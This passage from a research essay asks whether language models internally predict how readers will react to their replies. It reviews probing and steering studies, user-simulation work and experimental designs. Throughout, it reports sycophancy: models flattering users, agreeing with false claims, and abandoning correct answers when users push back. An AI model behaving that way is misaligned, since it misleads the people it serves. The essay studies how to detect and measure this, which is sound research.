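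A probe could get these near-perfect scores by detecting harmful text, without any information about the feedback, because the positive and negative examples differed in harmfulness by design. In the toxicity task, training rewarded toxic text, so the researchers swapped the positive and negative labels, and the accuracy was the same to within about 0.2 points. A toxicity detector can succeed at both tasks by reversing its output. In the movie task, the reward is a sum of word sentiments, so a sentiment detector would do as well as a reward detector. Running the same probes on each model before its feedback training would show how much the training added.

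Marks and colleagues also removed features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the movie task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and didn't change in the third. These features probably help the model write positive words, which makes them part of A.

### Sycophancy directions

Predicting a reader's approval would be most useful to a model that tells people what they want to hear. Researchers usually define this behavior, called sycophancy, by the content of the model's replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, measures how often models endorse a user's actions, counting only replies that take a clear position.

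Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three behaviors. Sycophantic agreement is agreeing with a user's false belief, such as 18 − 12 = 5, when the model answers 6 to a neutral question. Genuine agreement is agreeing with a user's correct claim. Sycophantic praise is a compliment such as "You are brilliant", whatever the answer. The researchers computed a direction for each behavior from the difference in average activations.

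In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99), nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07), and somewhat closer again from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both. The researchers then steered with each direction in turn. The table gives the average change in the intended behavior across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other behaviors in parentheses.

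| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The effects remained mostly separate on a harder set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Removing one behavior's directions from the activations also left the other two behaviors detectable in the later layers.

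If a single signal for "this will please the reader" produced both flattery and false agreement, steering with it should have increased both. None of these directions does that, although such a signal could still exist earlier in the network and feed into each of them. The later layers also separate agreement with correct claims from agreement with false ones. A user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 is presumably as glad to hear "you're right" as one who believes it is 6, so these layers seem to separate replies by truth rather than by how welcome they are.

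Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophantic agreement further into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In each conversation, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral. The user then pushes back, and the model under study either holds its position or gives in. The probes use the activations at the end of this final reply. The table shows their AUROC on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on and on the other kind.

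| Model | Facts to facts | Facts to opinions | Opinions to opinions | Opinions to facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The steering vectors for facts and opinions pointed in similar directions in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11). Steering Llama with two separate vectors reduced sycophancy about opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

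A user who pushes back wants the assistant to give in, whether the argument is about a fact or an opinion, so a signal for the user's satisfaction should carry over between the two. The signal mostly doesn't carry over in Llama, but it does in Gemma. The Gemma result could also come from a signal that the assistant has given in. Baez and colleagues caution that subtle differences between their datasets may have affected the results.

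In a third study, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the model the signal has the most influence. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and then objected with phrases like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

Probes on Gemma's residual stream detected these reversals with up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering the residual stream had erratic effects. Steering individual attention heads worked better. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried a strong signal, and steering them raised the accuracy of the second answers from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama. Instructing the models to stay truthful achieved about 48% in both, so in Llama steering was only slightly better than a prompt.

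These heads attend strongly to the user's expression of doubt, which is part of S0 because the user has already stated it. A model that has learned to back down whenever someone objects would need such heads, but would not need to predict how the user will feel about the retraction. Genadi and colleagues also found that their directions overlap little with directions earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness.

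### Why agreeing isn't the same as expecting approval

A steering vector that makes a model agree with the user could work in several ways. It might trigger a habit of agreeing that training has reinforced, make the user's objection seem stronger to the model, or make the claim itself seem true. It might also make the model expect the reader to be pleased, but the change in the reply is no better evidence for that explanation than for the others.

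If a model estimates how pleased the reader will be with its upcoming reply, artificially raising that estimate might not increase agreement. The model may flatter less because the estimate is already high, and lowering it might produce more flattery. A direction that reliably produces agreement could therefore be closer to an instruction to agree than to a forecast of approval.

The missing evidence is a case where agreement displeases the reader. Suppose one founder wants reassurance before signing a lease, and another is rehearsing for a skeptical panel of investors and wants objections. The assistant gives each of them an agreeing reply and a disagreeing one. The two kinds of signal should then differ at the end of the reply:

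| Reader | Reply | Agreement signal | Approval signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants reassurance | Agrees | High | High |
| Wants reassurance | Disagrees | Low | Low |
| Wants objections | Agrees | High | Low |
| Wants objections | Disagrees | Low | High |

The researcher would subtract the probe's output for the disagreeing reply from its output for the agreeing one. An agreement direction gives a positive difference for both founders, whereas an approval direction must give a positive difference for the first founder and a negative one for the second.

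If the second founder explicitly asks for objections, a probe can produce the same pattern by detecting whether the reply followed the request. The test should therefore include people who ask for blunt criticism and resent it when they get it. The probe's output should match how much these readers say they liked the reply, even when that conflicts with what they asked for. This test would not show whether editing the estimate changes the reply.

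### Probes trained on people's ratings

The most direct evidence would come from a probe trained to predict how people rate the replies they receive from a model, using that model's activations from before anyone gave a rating. No published study seems to have done this, although several come close in some respects.

Some papers use real user reactions but don't train such a probe. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains models on the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) collects users' own reports of dissatisfaction and tests how well it can be detected from their next message. It can be detected only partly, which is further evidence that U is an imperfect substitute for S1. Other "satisfaction" labels aren't based on users' reports. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model assigned the satisfaction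 scores. Reviewers then checked them partly by looking for words like "no" or expressions of thanks in the next message, so a probe trained on those scores would partly be a probe for U.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* is the closest match. It used conversations where a person had chosen the better of two final replies. The model received each conversation up to the end of one reply, so its input didn't include the person's choice. A linear probe on the model's activations picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs and a small nonlinear network did so in 64.9%, compared with 50% for guessing and 51.8% for always choosing the longer reply. When the linear probe labeled single replies as chosen or rejected, it was right only 54.9% of the time.

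The first version of that paper reported 95.2% for a larger network, a figure that the current version withdraws. The test had always presented the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to favor whichever reply came first. When the replies swapped places, its accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 19.2%. The correction scores each pair in both orders. If s(x, y) is the network's preference for x when x comes first, the corrected score for reply c over reply d is

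½[s(c, d) − s(d, c)]

which cancels any constant bonus for being first. Accuracy then fell to 64.7%.

Even the corrected result isn't clear evidence that the model predicts approval. A choice between two replies shows which one a person preferred, but that person may have disliked both. The model was also reading another model's replies rather than its own. And the probe may have picked up qualities that most people value, such as clarity or harmlessness, in which case it would give the same output for every reader.

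A public dataset called PRISM could help with that last problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes how participants first stated what they wanted from an AI, then talked to chatbots and rated several responses. The median range of ratings within a conversation was 52 points. A researcher could run a model on each conversation up to the end of a response and train a probe on the activations there to predict the participant's rating. This would be evidence that the model predicts approval only if the probe could predict how one participant's ratings differ from those most people would give the same responses, and do so better than a classifier that reads the same text. PRISM dates from late 2023, so a current model would be predicting reactions to an older chatbot's responses. Testing whether a model predicts approval of its own responses would require new ratings of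 those responses.

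## Predicting the next user message

A model could come to estimate a reader's reaction without any training to please people. A lot of the text that language models learn to predict consists of people answering each other. Anyone who can guess how a reply will make a person feel has a better chance of guessing what that person will write next. The argument has three premises:

1. The text that models learn from includes people's replies to what others have written.
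2. Those replies depend on the reader's state after reading, S1.
3. A model therefore predicts replies better if it tracks that state.

If all three hold, we should expect to find S1 in the activations of a model trained only to predict text. Finding S1 would then not be evidence that the model chooses its words for their effect on the reader.

As a formula, for a conversation q and a response a, the probability of the next message U is

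P(U | q, a) = Σ_s P(U | s, q, a) P(s | q, a)

The sum runs over the states s that the reader might be in after reading. P(s | q, a) is the probability of each state, and P(U | s, q, a) is the probability that a reader in that state writes U.

Courteous criticism of the meal-delivery plan deflates the proud founder with probability 0.7 and the doubtful investor with probability 0.1. If deflated readers reply with a short, polite message 60% of the time, and other readers do so 20% of the time, the probability of such a message is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48 for the founder and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24 for the investor. A model that ignored the difference between the two readers would have to give the message the same probability for both.

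However, the formula doesn't show that a model computes S1, because it holds for any variable s, even the weather where the reader lives. A model could learn the left-hand side directly, as a rule that people who proudly share a plan and get criticism send a short, polite message 48% of the time. Estimating S1 also can't give the model new information, because the estimate has to come from q and a, which the model already has.

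Estimating the reader's state can reduce the number of probabilities a model has to learn. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of conversation, 100 kinds of next message and 5 reader states. Learning a separate probability for every pairing of conversation and message takes 100,000 numbers. If the message depends on the conversation only through the reader's state, the model needs only 5,500: 1,000 × 5 for the states and 5 × 100 for the messages. Training should favor this shortcut, since a model has limited capacity and most pairings never appear in its training data. But the five most useful categories may be summaries of U, such as "will write something short" and "will ask for more detail", rather than feelings or beliefs.

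### What readers think and what they write

The first premise is safe to assume for pretraining data, which includes forums and novels. Novelists often state outright how a character takes bad news. Many chat logs, however, don't record the user's reaction because they end after the first response. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that over 60% of the conversations in one of two large public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 67% in the other consist of a single request and a single response.

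To find out what transcripts leave out, Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person did two everyday tasks of their own choice, such as planning a trip, with one of 20 language models. Buttons under the messages let them note their reactions to the assistant's messages and their reasons for sending their own, and the assistant never saw these notes. The study collected 2,155 conversations, with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes.

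The dataset pairs each reaction, which is a report of S1, with the user's next message, U, so it shows how far the two differ. GPT-5.4 rated how much of each reaction the next message conveyed, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything), and the average was 2.00. The messages conveyed more of the users' reasons for sending them, with an average of 3.22.

One user asked for a three-day workout plan and got it, along with pages of advice on food and cardio. The user was annoyed and wrote in a private note: "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition." But their next message just asked for a five-day diet plan. Another user asked for a quick meal before the gym, then replied to the suggestions that they had no microwave. That sounds like a complaint, but their private note praised the response as very detailed and well organized.

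Some of this gap exists because satisfied people rarely say so, and clear approval made up 72.2% of the reactions. But people also kept dissatisfaction to themselves. In the same conversations, the researchers found 1,000 cases in people's private thoughts and only 450 in their messages.

The second premise is therefore only partly true. Most messages after the first carried on with the task, and users mostly did this whatever they had thought of the response. A question about diet is a natural sequel to a workout plan, whether the user is annoyed or delighted. When the state makes no difference to the message, P(U | s, q, a) is the same for every s and comes out of the sum:

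P(U | q, a) × Σ_s P(s | q, a) = P(U | q, a)

In such cases a model can predict U perfectly well from the topic and gain nothing by tracking S1.

In other cases, the user's reaction determines their next message. One user discussing anxiety noted privately that the assistant kept asking questions, then asked it why it did that instead of offering solutions.

The notes are an imperfect measure of S1. Jin and colleagues point out that people who know they must report a reaction may form a clearer or more extreme one, and that people can report only what they are conscious of. Writing down a complaint might also make someone more likely to voice it, or less likely because writing it down has already relieved their frustration. And most of the notes are opinions about the response, so they are better evidence of approval than of changes in belief. Even so, the notes are much closer to S1 than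 anything in an ordinary chat log, and researchers could use them as labels for a probe.

### Does tracking the state improve predictions?

Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to predict users' next messages, with and without access to the private thoughts. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for how closely its meaning matched the real message. Access to the thoughts raised the average score from 21.6 to 30.6.

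In one conversation, a user asked what to do in Paris and received an itinerary of about 1,500 words. None of the three models predicted an objection to its length from the conversation alone, and two predicted that the user would cheerfully supply details for a better plan. Once they knew that the user privately found it "almost overwhelming", all three correctly predicted a request for a shorter list. Knowing a user's thoughts can also lead to wrong predictions. A user who wanted to learn the piano privately disliked the assistant's bullet points but never mentioned them, and Gemini predicted a complaint about formatting.

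The researchers used only examples where a language model had rated the thoughts as informative, so the benefit for a typical message is probably smaller. The experiment also measures how much it helps a model to be told the reader's state. In an ordinary conversation, a model has to infer that state, and the same three models were bad at this. Their guesses at users' reactions averaged 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to the real ones, even though the models could see the user's next message when there was one. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The three models' activations might also contain more information about users' reactions than their answers show, as probes have found for users' ages.

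A fairer test of the third premise would measure whether the model predicts better when it first estimates the state. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, did something like this with models that play the user. They trained some versions of Gemma 3 to write the user's next message directly, and others to first write a hidden assessment of the assistant's response, with an inner thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a few other entries. Writing the assessment first splits the prediction into the same two steps as the formula.

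They used perplexity to measure how well each version predicted real users' messages. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They also used an F1 score to compare when simulated and real users criticized the assistant. The score is high only if simulated users criticize the assistant in most of the places where real users did, and in few others.

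| Size of simulator | Perplexity, message only | Perplexity, assessment first | F1 for criticism, message only | F1 for criticism, assessment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 4.05 | 3.65 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| 12 billion | 3.33 | 3.13 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| 27 billion | 3.30 | 3.11 | 73.8 | 69.9 |

Simulators that wrote an assessment first predicted the real messages somewhat better, but those that wrote the message directly matched users' criticism slightly better. A model can evidently learn a lot about U without writing out S1.

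The assessments are also a doubtful stand-in for S1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each training example after seeing the user's next message. It labeled about 85% of the reactions neutral and only 1.3% as praise, whereas most of the private reactions in *ThoughtTrace* were approving. The two studies used different conversations, but the contrast suggests that an assessment based on U misses most quiet satisfaction. The simulators may have benefited mainly from drafting what to say. When the 12-billion-parameter model's assessment contained only the rating, perplexity was 3.63, worse than with no assessment. With only the inner thought, it was 3.29.

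The simulators' ratings did correlate with those of real people. In 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, the average of a simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the person's own rating, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for untrained models of the same sizes playing a user. So training on users' messages, with guesses at the thoughts behind them, can teach a model something about approval.

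### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even if a model uses S1 to predict replies, it may not need the estimate before or during the response, when the next token belongs to the assistant. It could instead compute the reader's state at the marker that opens the user's turn, by attending to the response. In a live chat, the model stops generating before that marker, so an estimate that first appears there can't influence the response.

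*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations at one token can help predict much later ones. In **pre-caching**, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. **Breadcrumbs** are features that the model needs to predict the next token anyway and that also happen to help later.

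With pre-caching, the model would estimate how deflated the founder will be when it reaches the word "but" in its reply, so that it could later predict the response "ok, thanks". With breadcrumbs, it would represent only that the founder is proud and that the reply is turning critical, because both facts help it choose tactful words. Those facts would also help it predict the founder's message later. A probe could combine them into a forecast of deflation even if the model hadn't made one.

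Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. A model's error at a late token can change what it computes at earlier ones, since attention carries information forward from them. If ℓ_j is the error at position j and θ_i is the copy of the model's weights in use at position i, the training signal is

Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms where j is greater than i reward work at position i that helps at a later position j. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but training doesn't reward it for preparing information for later ones.

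The first test used an artificial task. The model read a series of random numbers and usually had to output the current one. With probability p, it instead had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small model, so it helps to compute each one as its number arrives. When p is 0.01, any given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary model still computed each sine as its number arrived. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

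Ordinary language showed much less pre-caching. A small GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in a series of models up to 2.8 billion parameters. Today's models are far larger, so pre-caching could be more important in them.

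*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third possibility, **circuit sharing**. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a skill it learns because it is useful at some positions also operates at others where it isn't. A model that has learned to follow a listener's feelings to predict the listener's replies might also follow them during an assistant's turn, even if its predictions there don't depend on them.

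They studied a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Its activations encoded squares that had no bearing on the next legal move, though less accurately than squares that did. Pre-caching and circuit sharing had both contributed to these seemingly useless features. In Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, the features that helped most in predicting tokens up to five places ahead tended to be those that mainly affect the next token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

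These findings all concern short distances. Wu and colleagues trained their language models on sequences of 64 tokens, while the median assistant message in *ThoughtTrace* is 561 tokens long. Nobody has shown that a model prepares for a user's message several hundred tokens before it arrives.

### When user turns drop out of training

The argument so far applies to pretraining. Once developers mask the user's turns in later training, the error that training reduces, called the loss, becomes

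L = −Σ_t m_t log P(x_t | x_{<t})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 1 if the assistant wrote it and 0 if the user did.

Masking removes the direct reward for predicting the next user message and any reward for preparing that prediction during the response. It doesn't erase what the model learned in pretraining, although later training may weaken or overwrite it. Skills shared between the user and assistant roles can also survive because they help the assistant. For instance, a model needs to recognize disappointment to respond to it.

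Training on longer conversations could reward an estimate of S1 directly. After the founder writes "ok, thanks", a good assistant might offer encouragement, and the loss includes those words because they are part of the assistant's turn. It is hard to tell from that message how the founder feels, but the criticism before it suggests deflation. An estimate of S1 is therefore useful to the model at this point, whereas a forecast of U is not, because U has already arrived. But the model could first estimate S1 here, without having predicted it while writing the criticism.

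If next-turn prediction explains a signal for S1, the signal should already be present in the pretrained model, and we shouldn't expect masked training to strengthen it. A signal that is much stronger in the finished assistant would need another explanation, such as training on scores.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how well models at different stages of training predict what users write. They tested pretrained and assistant versions of Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They also trained their own models, UserLM, on 343,951 WildChat conversations, computing the loss on the user's words instead of the assistant's. The table shows perplexity on messages from users who weren't in the training data.

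| Model | WildChat, 1 billion | WildChat, 8 billion | PRISM, 1 billion | PRISM, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 37.7 | 98.3 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| Assistant | 26.1 | 26.2 | 35.0 | 40.3 |
| UserLM | 8.3 | 5.6 | 18.6 | 14.9 |

Surprisingly, the assistants predicted users' words better than the pretrained models did. This is probably because the pretrained models had little exposure to the chat format, which would also explain why the larger one did worse. User models trained from pretrained models did better than those trained from assistants, so assistant training seems to move a model away from the way users write.

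The assistants also played users badly. In one test, each model played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know. GPT-4o stayed in character by leaving the question unanswered only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o mini and 94% for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real user had.

### Models that write the user's turn

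*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested whether assistants can produce a plausible reaction to their own answers. After the model answered a question, the researchers appended the marker that opens the user's turn and let the model keep writing, without instructing it to play a user. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the text was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 90.5% of the time.

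The test covered 11 models with downloadable weights: eight sizes of Qwen3.5, two of gpt-oss, and GLM-4.7. The questions came from five benchmarks, including GSM8K (grade-school math), GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) and IFBench (following detailed instructions).

With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, genuine follow-ups were rare. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.6% in the smallest model to 96.8% in the largest, but the share of genuine follow-ups never exceeded 1%. That share was higher in some cases on other benchmarks, including 17% to 21% for the two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond.

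The results changed when the models sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities (temperature 1). The table shows the percentage of genuine follow-ups for four of the Qwen3.5 models with greedy decoding and with sampling.

| Parameters | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1.0 → 13.7 | 0.5 → 16.2 | 3.0 → 27.7 |
| 9 billion | 0.5 → 7.7 | 13.1 → 19.7 | 2.0 → 36.0 |
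| 27 billion | 0.0 → 22.0 | 1.5 → 35.9 | 1.0 → 30.7 |
| 397 billion | 0.8 → 18.0 | 0.5 → 12.1 | 9.7 → 43.7 |

So these models can write a reaction, but it isn't their most likely output. Larger models weren't consistently better at it, and sampling didn't help everywhere. The larger gpt-oss model stayed at 0.1% on GSM8K, although the smaller one reached 47% on GPQA Diamond.

The model families failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 models mostly repeated the user's original question (78.5% of cases), gpt-oss models usually continued writing as the assistant (70.2%), and GLM-4.7 often wrote plans for an answer (43.0%).

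As a control, the researchers cut off at least the last quarter of each answer before asking the models for the user's next message. If the models take the answer into account, an obviously unfinished one should lead to more follow-ups. On GSM8K, genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 55% in GLM-4.7, with messages such as "Complete your answer", and from 0% to 24% in gpt-oss-120b. They stayed at zero in Qwen3.5-27B. Adding a question like "What do you think?" to the end of the answer raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from 1.3% to 25.7% on IFBench.

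These controls show that some models use the content of the answer when they write as the user, but not that the models represent a dissatisfied reader. A sentence that breaks off is a surface cue, and a model could learn that people respond by asking for the rest even if the model never estimates how anyone feels.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-2B further to collaborate better over several turns. They trained one version to imitate about 5,000 example conversations, computing the loss only on the assistant's turns. They trained the other with reinforcement learning, rewarding it based on how well whole conversations went.

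| Measure | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups, IFBench | 1.0% | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | 2.0% | 46.0% | 9.1% |
| Follow-ups, HealthBench | 36.7% | 54.4% | 46.5% |
| Follow-ups, Coval | 19.4% | 45.2% | 29.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 62.9% | 40.3% | 67.4% |

Both methods made the model better at writing user turns, although neither trained it to write them. On IFBench and GPQA Diamond, the improvement could come from changes in the assistant's answers, since a collaborative assistant may ask more questions, which invite a response. That can't explain the improvement on HealthBench and Coval, where the assistant's messages came from existing conversations and were the same before and after training. Training on the assistant's turns evidently affects how the model writes user turns, even when user turns are left out of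 the loss. One possible reason is that the two roles share circuits, since they use the same weights.

Most of these models may represent the reader's reaction despite their low scores. Shekkizhar and colleagues limit their claims to behavior and note that a model could encode a lot about the conversation while repeating the prompt. If a model was trained mostly on single questions and answers, the most likely text after a user marker is a new question, whatever the model has inferred about the last reader. What it inferred might affect the assistant's words but not those of a simulated user.

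The scoring also favors users who say what they think. The founder's "ok, thanks" doesn't refer to anything specific in the assistant's reply, so a judge could easily reject it as too short or generic. A model that correctly predicted that the founder would feel deflated and reply "ok, thanks" might therefore score zero.

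## Choosing data that separate a predicted reaction from a predicted message

Only exchanges where a reader's reaction and next message differ can show which of the two a probe is reading.

### The conflict set

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 exchanges and label each reader's private reaction as pleased or displeased, and their next message as approving or disapproving. The two labels agree in 900 exchanges and conflict in the other 100, which form the conflict set. The deflated founder's "ok, thanks" is in this set. The researchers then train a probe to predict the reaction from activations at the end of the response, and test it on all 1,000 exchanges.

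| Exchanges | Number | Probe matches the reaction | Probe matches the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction and message agree | 900 | 810 (90%) | 810 (90%) |
| Reaction and message are opposite | 100 | 30 (30%) | 70 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 880 (88%) |

The reaction probe's overall accuracy is 84%, but copying the message label would predict 90% of the reactions correctly. In the conflict set, where the message and reaction labels differ, the probe's prediction matches the message label in 70% of cases. There are only two labels, so it is wrong about the reaction in all of those cases. Over the whole collection, the probe therefore predicts messages better than reactions.

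The conflict set has to be large enough to show this. In a test of 100 exchanges, only 10 would conflict, and the probe would get about 3 of them right. Random guessing would get 3 or fewer right 17% of the time. Researchers therefore need to look for conflicting cases deliberately, and it also helps to include them in training. If half of the approving messages and half of the disapproving ones come from readers who feel the opposite, the message doesn't predict the reaction, so the probe has to rely on something else.

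Even then, a probe that follows the message might be detecting courtesy in the conversation rather than a forecast of U, since courteous people tend to write approving messages.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, built a conflict set from models' reasoning. In their logic puzzles, a model often names a wrong candidate before it reaches the right one. They took the activations just before the first wrong name, in cases where the model hadn't yet named the right one. They then trained one probe to predict the next name and another of the same kind to predict the final answer.

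| Model | Next name (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the final answer was 85.7% accurate one token before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion, but only 18.2% accurate 16 tokens before. Someone who had tested only the later position might have thought the probe was detecting a decision, when it could have been detecting the next word.

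The pattern reversed on multiple-choice questions, where probes on Qwen3-8B beat a simple baseline by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 points for the option the model would mention next. The model, the task, the tokens and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Researchers therefore can't assume that either the reaction or the message will dominate, and should train a probe for each at the same token and compare them.

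### Six designs

Conflicting cases are rare in ordinary chats, but researchers can create them by holding some of the five quantities fixed while others vary.

| Design | Example | Rules out | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, different responses | The founder gets either courteous criticism or praise | S0 | A, R and U |
| Same response, different readers | The founder and the doubtful investor get the same criticism | A, and any R that ignores the reader | S0 and U |
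| Readers who react but never reply | Readers rate their feelings and write nothing | U as a source of labels | S0, A and R |
| Different reactions, same message | A deflated reader and a relieved one both write "ok, thanks" | The wording of U | S0, A and R |
| Same reaction, different styles or languages | One deflated reader writes "ok, thanks" and another complains at length in Portuguese | The wording of U | S0, A, R and the general attitude in U |
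| A reader who isn't the next speaker | In a group chat, the assistant answers the founder, but a cofounder writes next | U, unless the cofounder mentions the founder's mood | S0, A and R |

The first two designs are most useful together. Take the invented chances of deflation from earlier: 0.7 for the founder after courteous criticism and 0.1 after praise, and 0.1 and 0.2 for the investor. The effect of criticizing rather than praising differs between the two readers by

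(0.7 − 0.1) − (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.7

If a probe only adds an amount for the reader's mood to an amount for the harshness of the reply, both amounts cancel and the result is exactly zero, when calculated from the probe's total before the function g converts it into a probability. The comparison therefore detects a linear probe that estimates S1 fairly well by combining two things the model represents separately. Neither design does this alone.

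A feature for "this reply contradicts the user" would still pass this test, since criticism contradicts the founder and praise contradicts the investor. The data should include readers who hold the same view but react differently to disagreement, so that such a feature would fail.

In practice, a person can give a fresh reaction to only one reply. Researchers can assign replies at random to many similar people, or they can simulate the user. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) simulates the user to train an assistant that predicts how the user would respond to its drafts. The simulated user replies to the draft it sees, and after the conversation it states how it would have replied to each discarded draft. These labels are messages, so they belong to U. A simulated user could report its feelings instead, but those labels would describe the simulator's idea of a reader.

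The second design works only if readers react differently to the same text. In *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 81 adults read Chinese-language literary excerpts in seven segments. After each segment, they rated their feelings from 1 to 9 on three scales, including valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how intense it was). A typical reader's ratings correlated with the average of the other readers' ratings at r = 0.52 for valence and only 0.27 for arousal. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, but some may reflect individual differences that a probe could try to predict.

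These readers wrote no replies, so the study also fits the third design. It shows why removing U isn't enough, since readers' arousal can be partly predicted without the excerpt's text. The average pattern of arousal over the seven segments of the other excerpts correlated with readers' arousal at 0.47. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, rated each segment without seeing later ones. When readers' valence moved at least half a point against the usual pattern, the models got the direction right 69% to 76% of the time.

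So current models can predict something about how a text affects readers in general. But Su and colleagues tested the models' written ratings, not their activations, and their target was the average reader. This design removes messages from the labels, but a model could still imagine what a silent reader would have said.

In speech, the same words can express different reactions. In *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user who says "Okay, sounds good" may sound happy or hesitant. Human listeners could tell from 92% of the recordings whether the user was satisfied. The same scenarios also express one reaction in two ways. A user who dislikes a night flight either says that they would rather travel during the day, or says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. *Hear2Act* assigned the reactions and measured what assistants did after hearing them, so its method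 is useful for building matched pairs, but its results are not evidence that models predict reactions in advance.

Choosing users who sent the same message doesn't ensure that the model predicted the same message for each of them. The deflated founder and a contented user who asked about a train both wrote "ok, thanks", but a model might have given the founder a 30% chance of complaining and the other user a 2% chance. A probe for the predicted message would separate these two users even though their actual messages are identical. Ruling this out requires comparing the model's whole distribution over possible next messages for each user.

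### The incremental test

The incremental test asks whether activations help to predict S1 once a predictor already has everything else. Let T be the text of the conversation and the response, P_U the model's own distribution over next messages, and h the activations. The quantity of interest is

gain = Perf(T, S0, P_U, h) − Perf(T, S0, P_U)

where Perf is how well a predictor does on new cases with those inputs. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed this kind of subtraction in place of the more common one, which scores the activations and the baseline separately. In an invented case, a text classifier gets 80% of reactions right, a probe gets 75%, and a predictor with both inputs gets 85%. Comparing the first two suggests that the activations are worthless, but they add five points.

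Readers can report S0 before they see the response. To estimate P_U, researchers could have the model write 50 possible next messages and count the complaints, thanks and new requests. Chat assistants are often bad at writing user turns, so a model trained to simulate users should supply a second estimate. If both estimates are poor, any information about U that they miss but the activations contain will look like S1.

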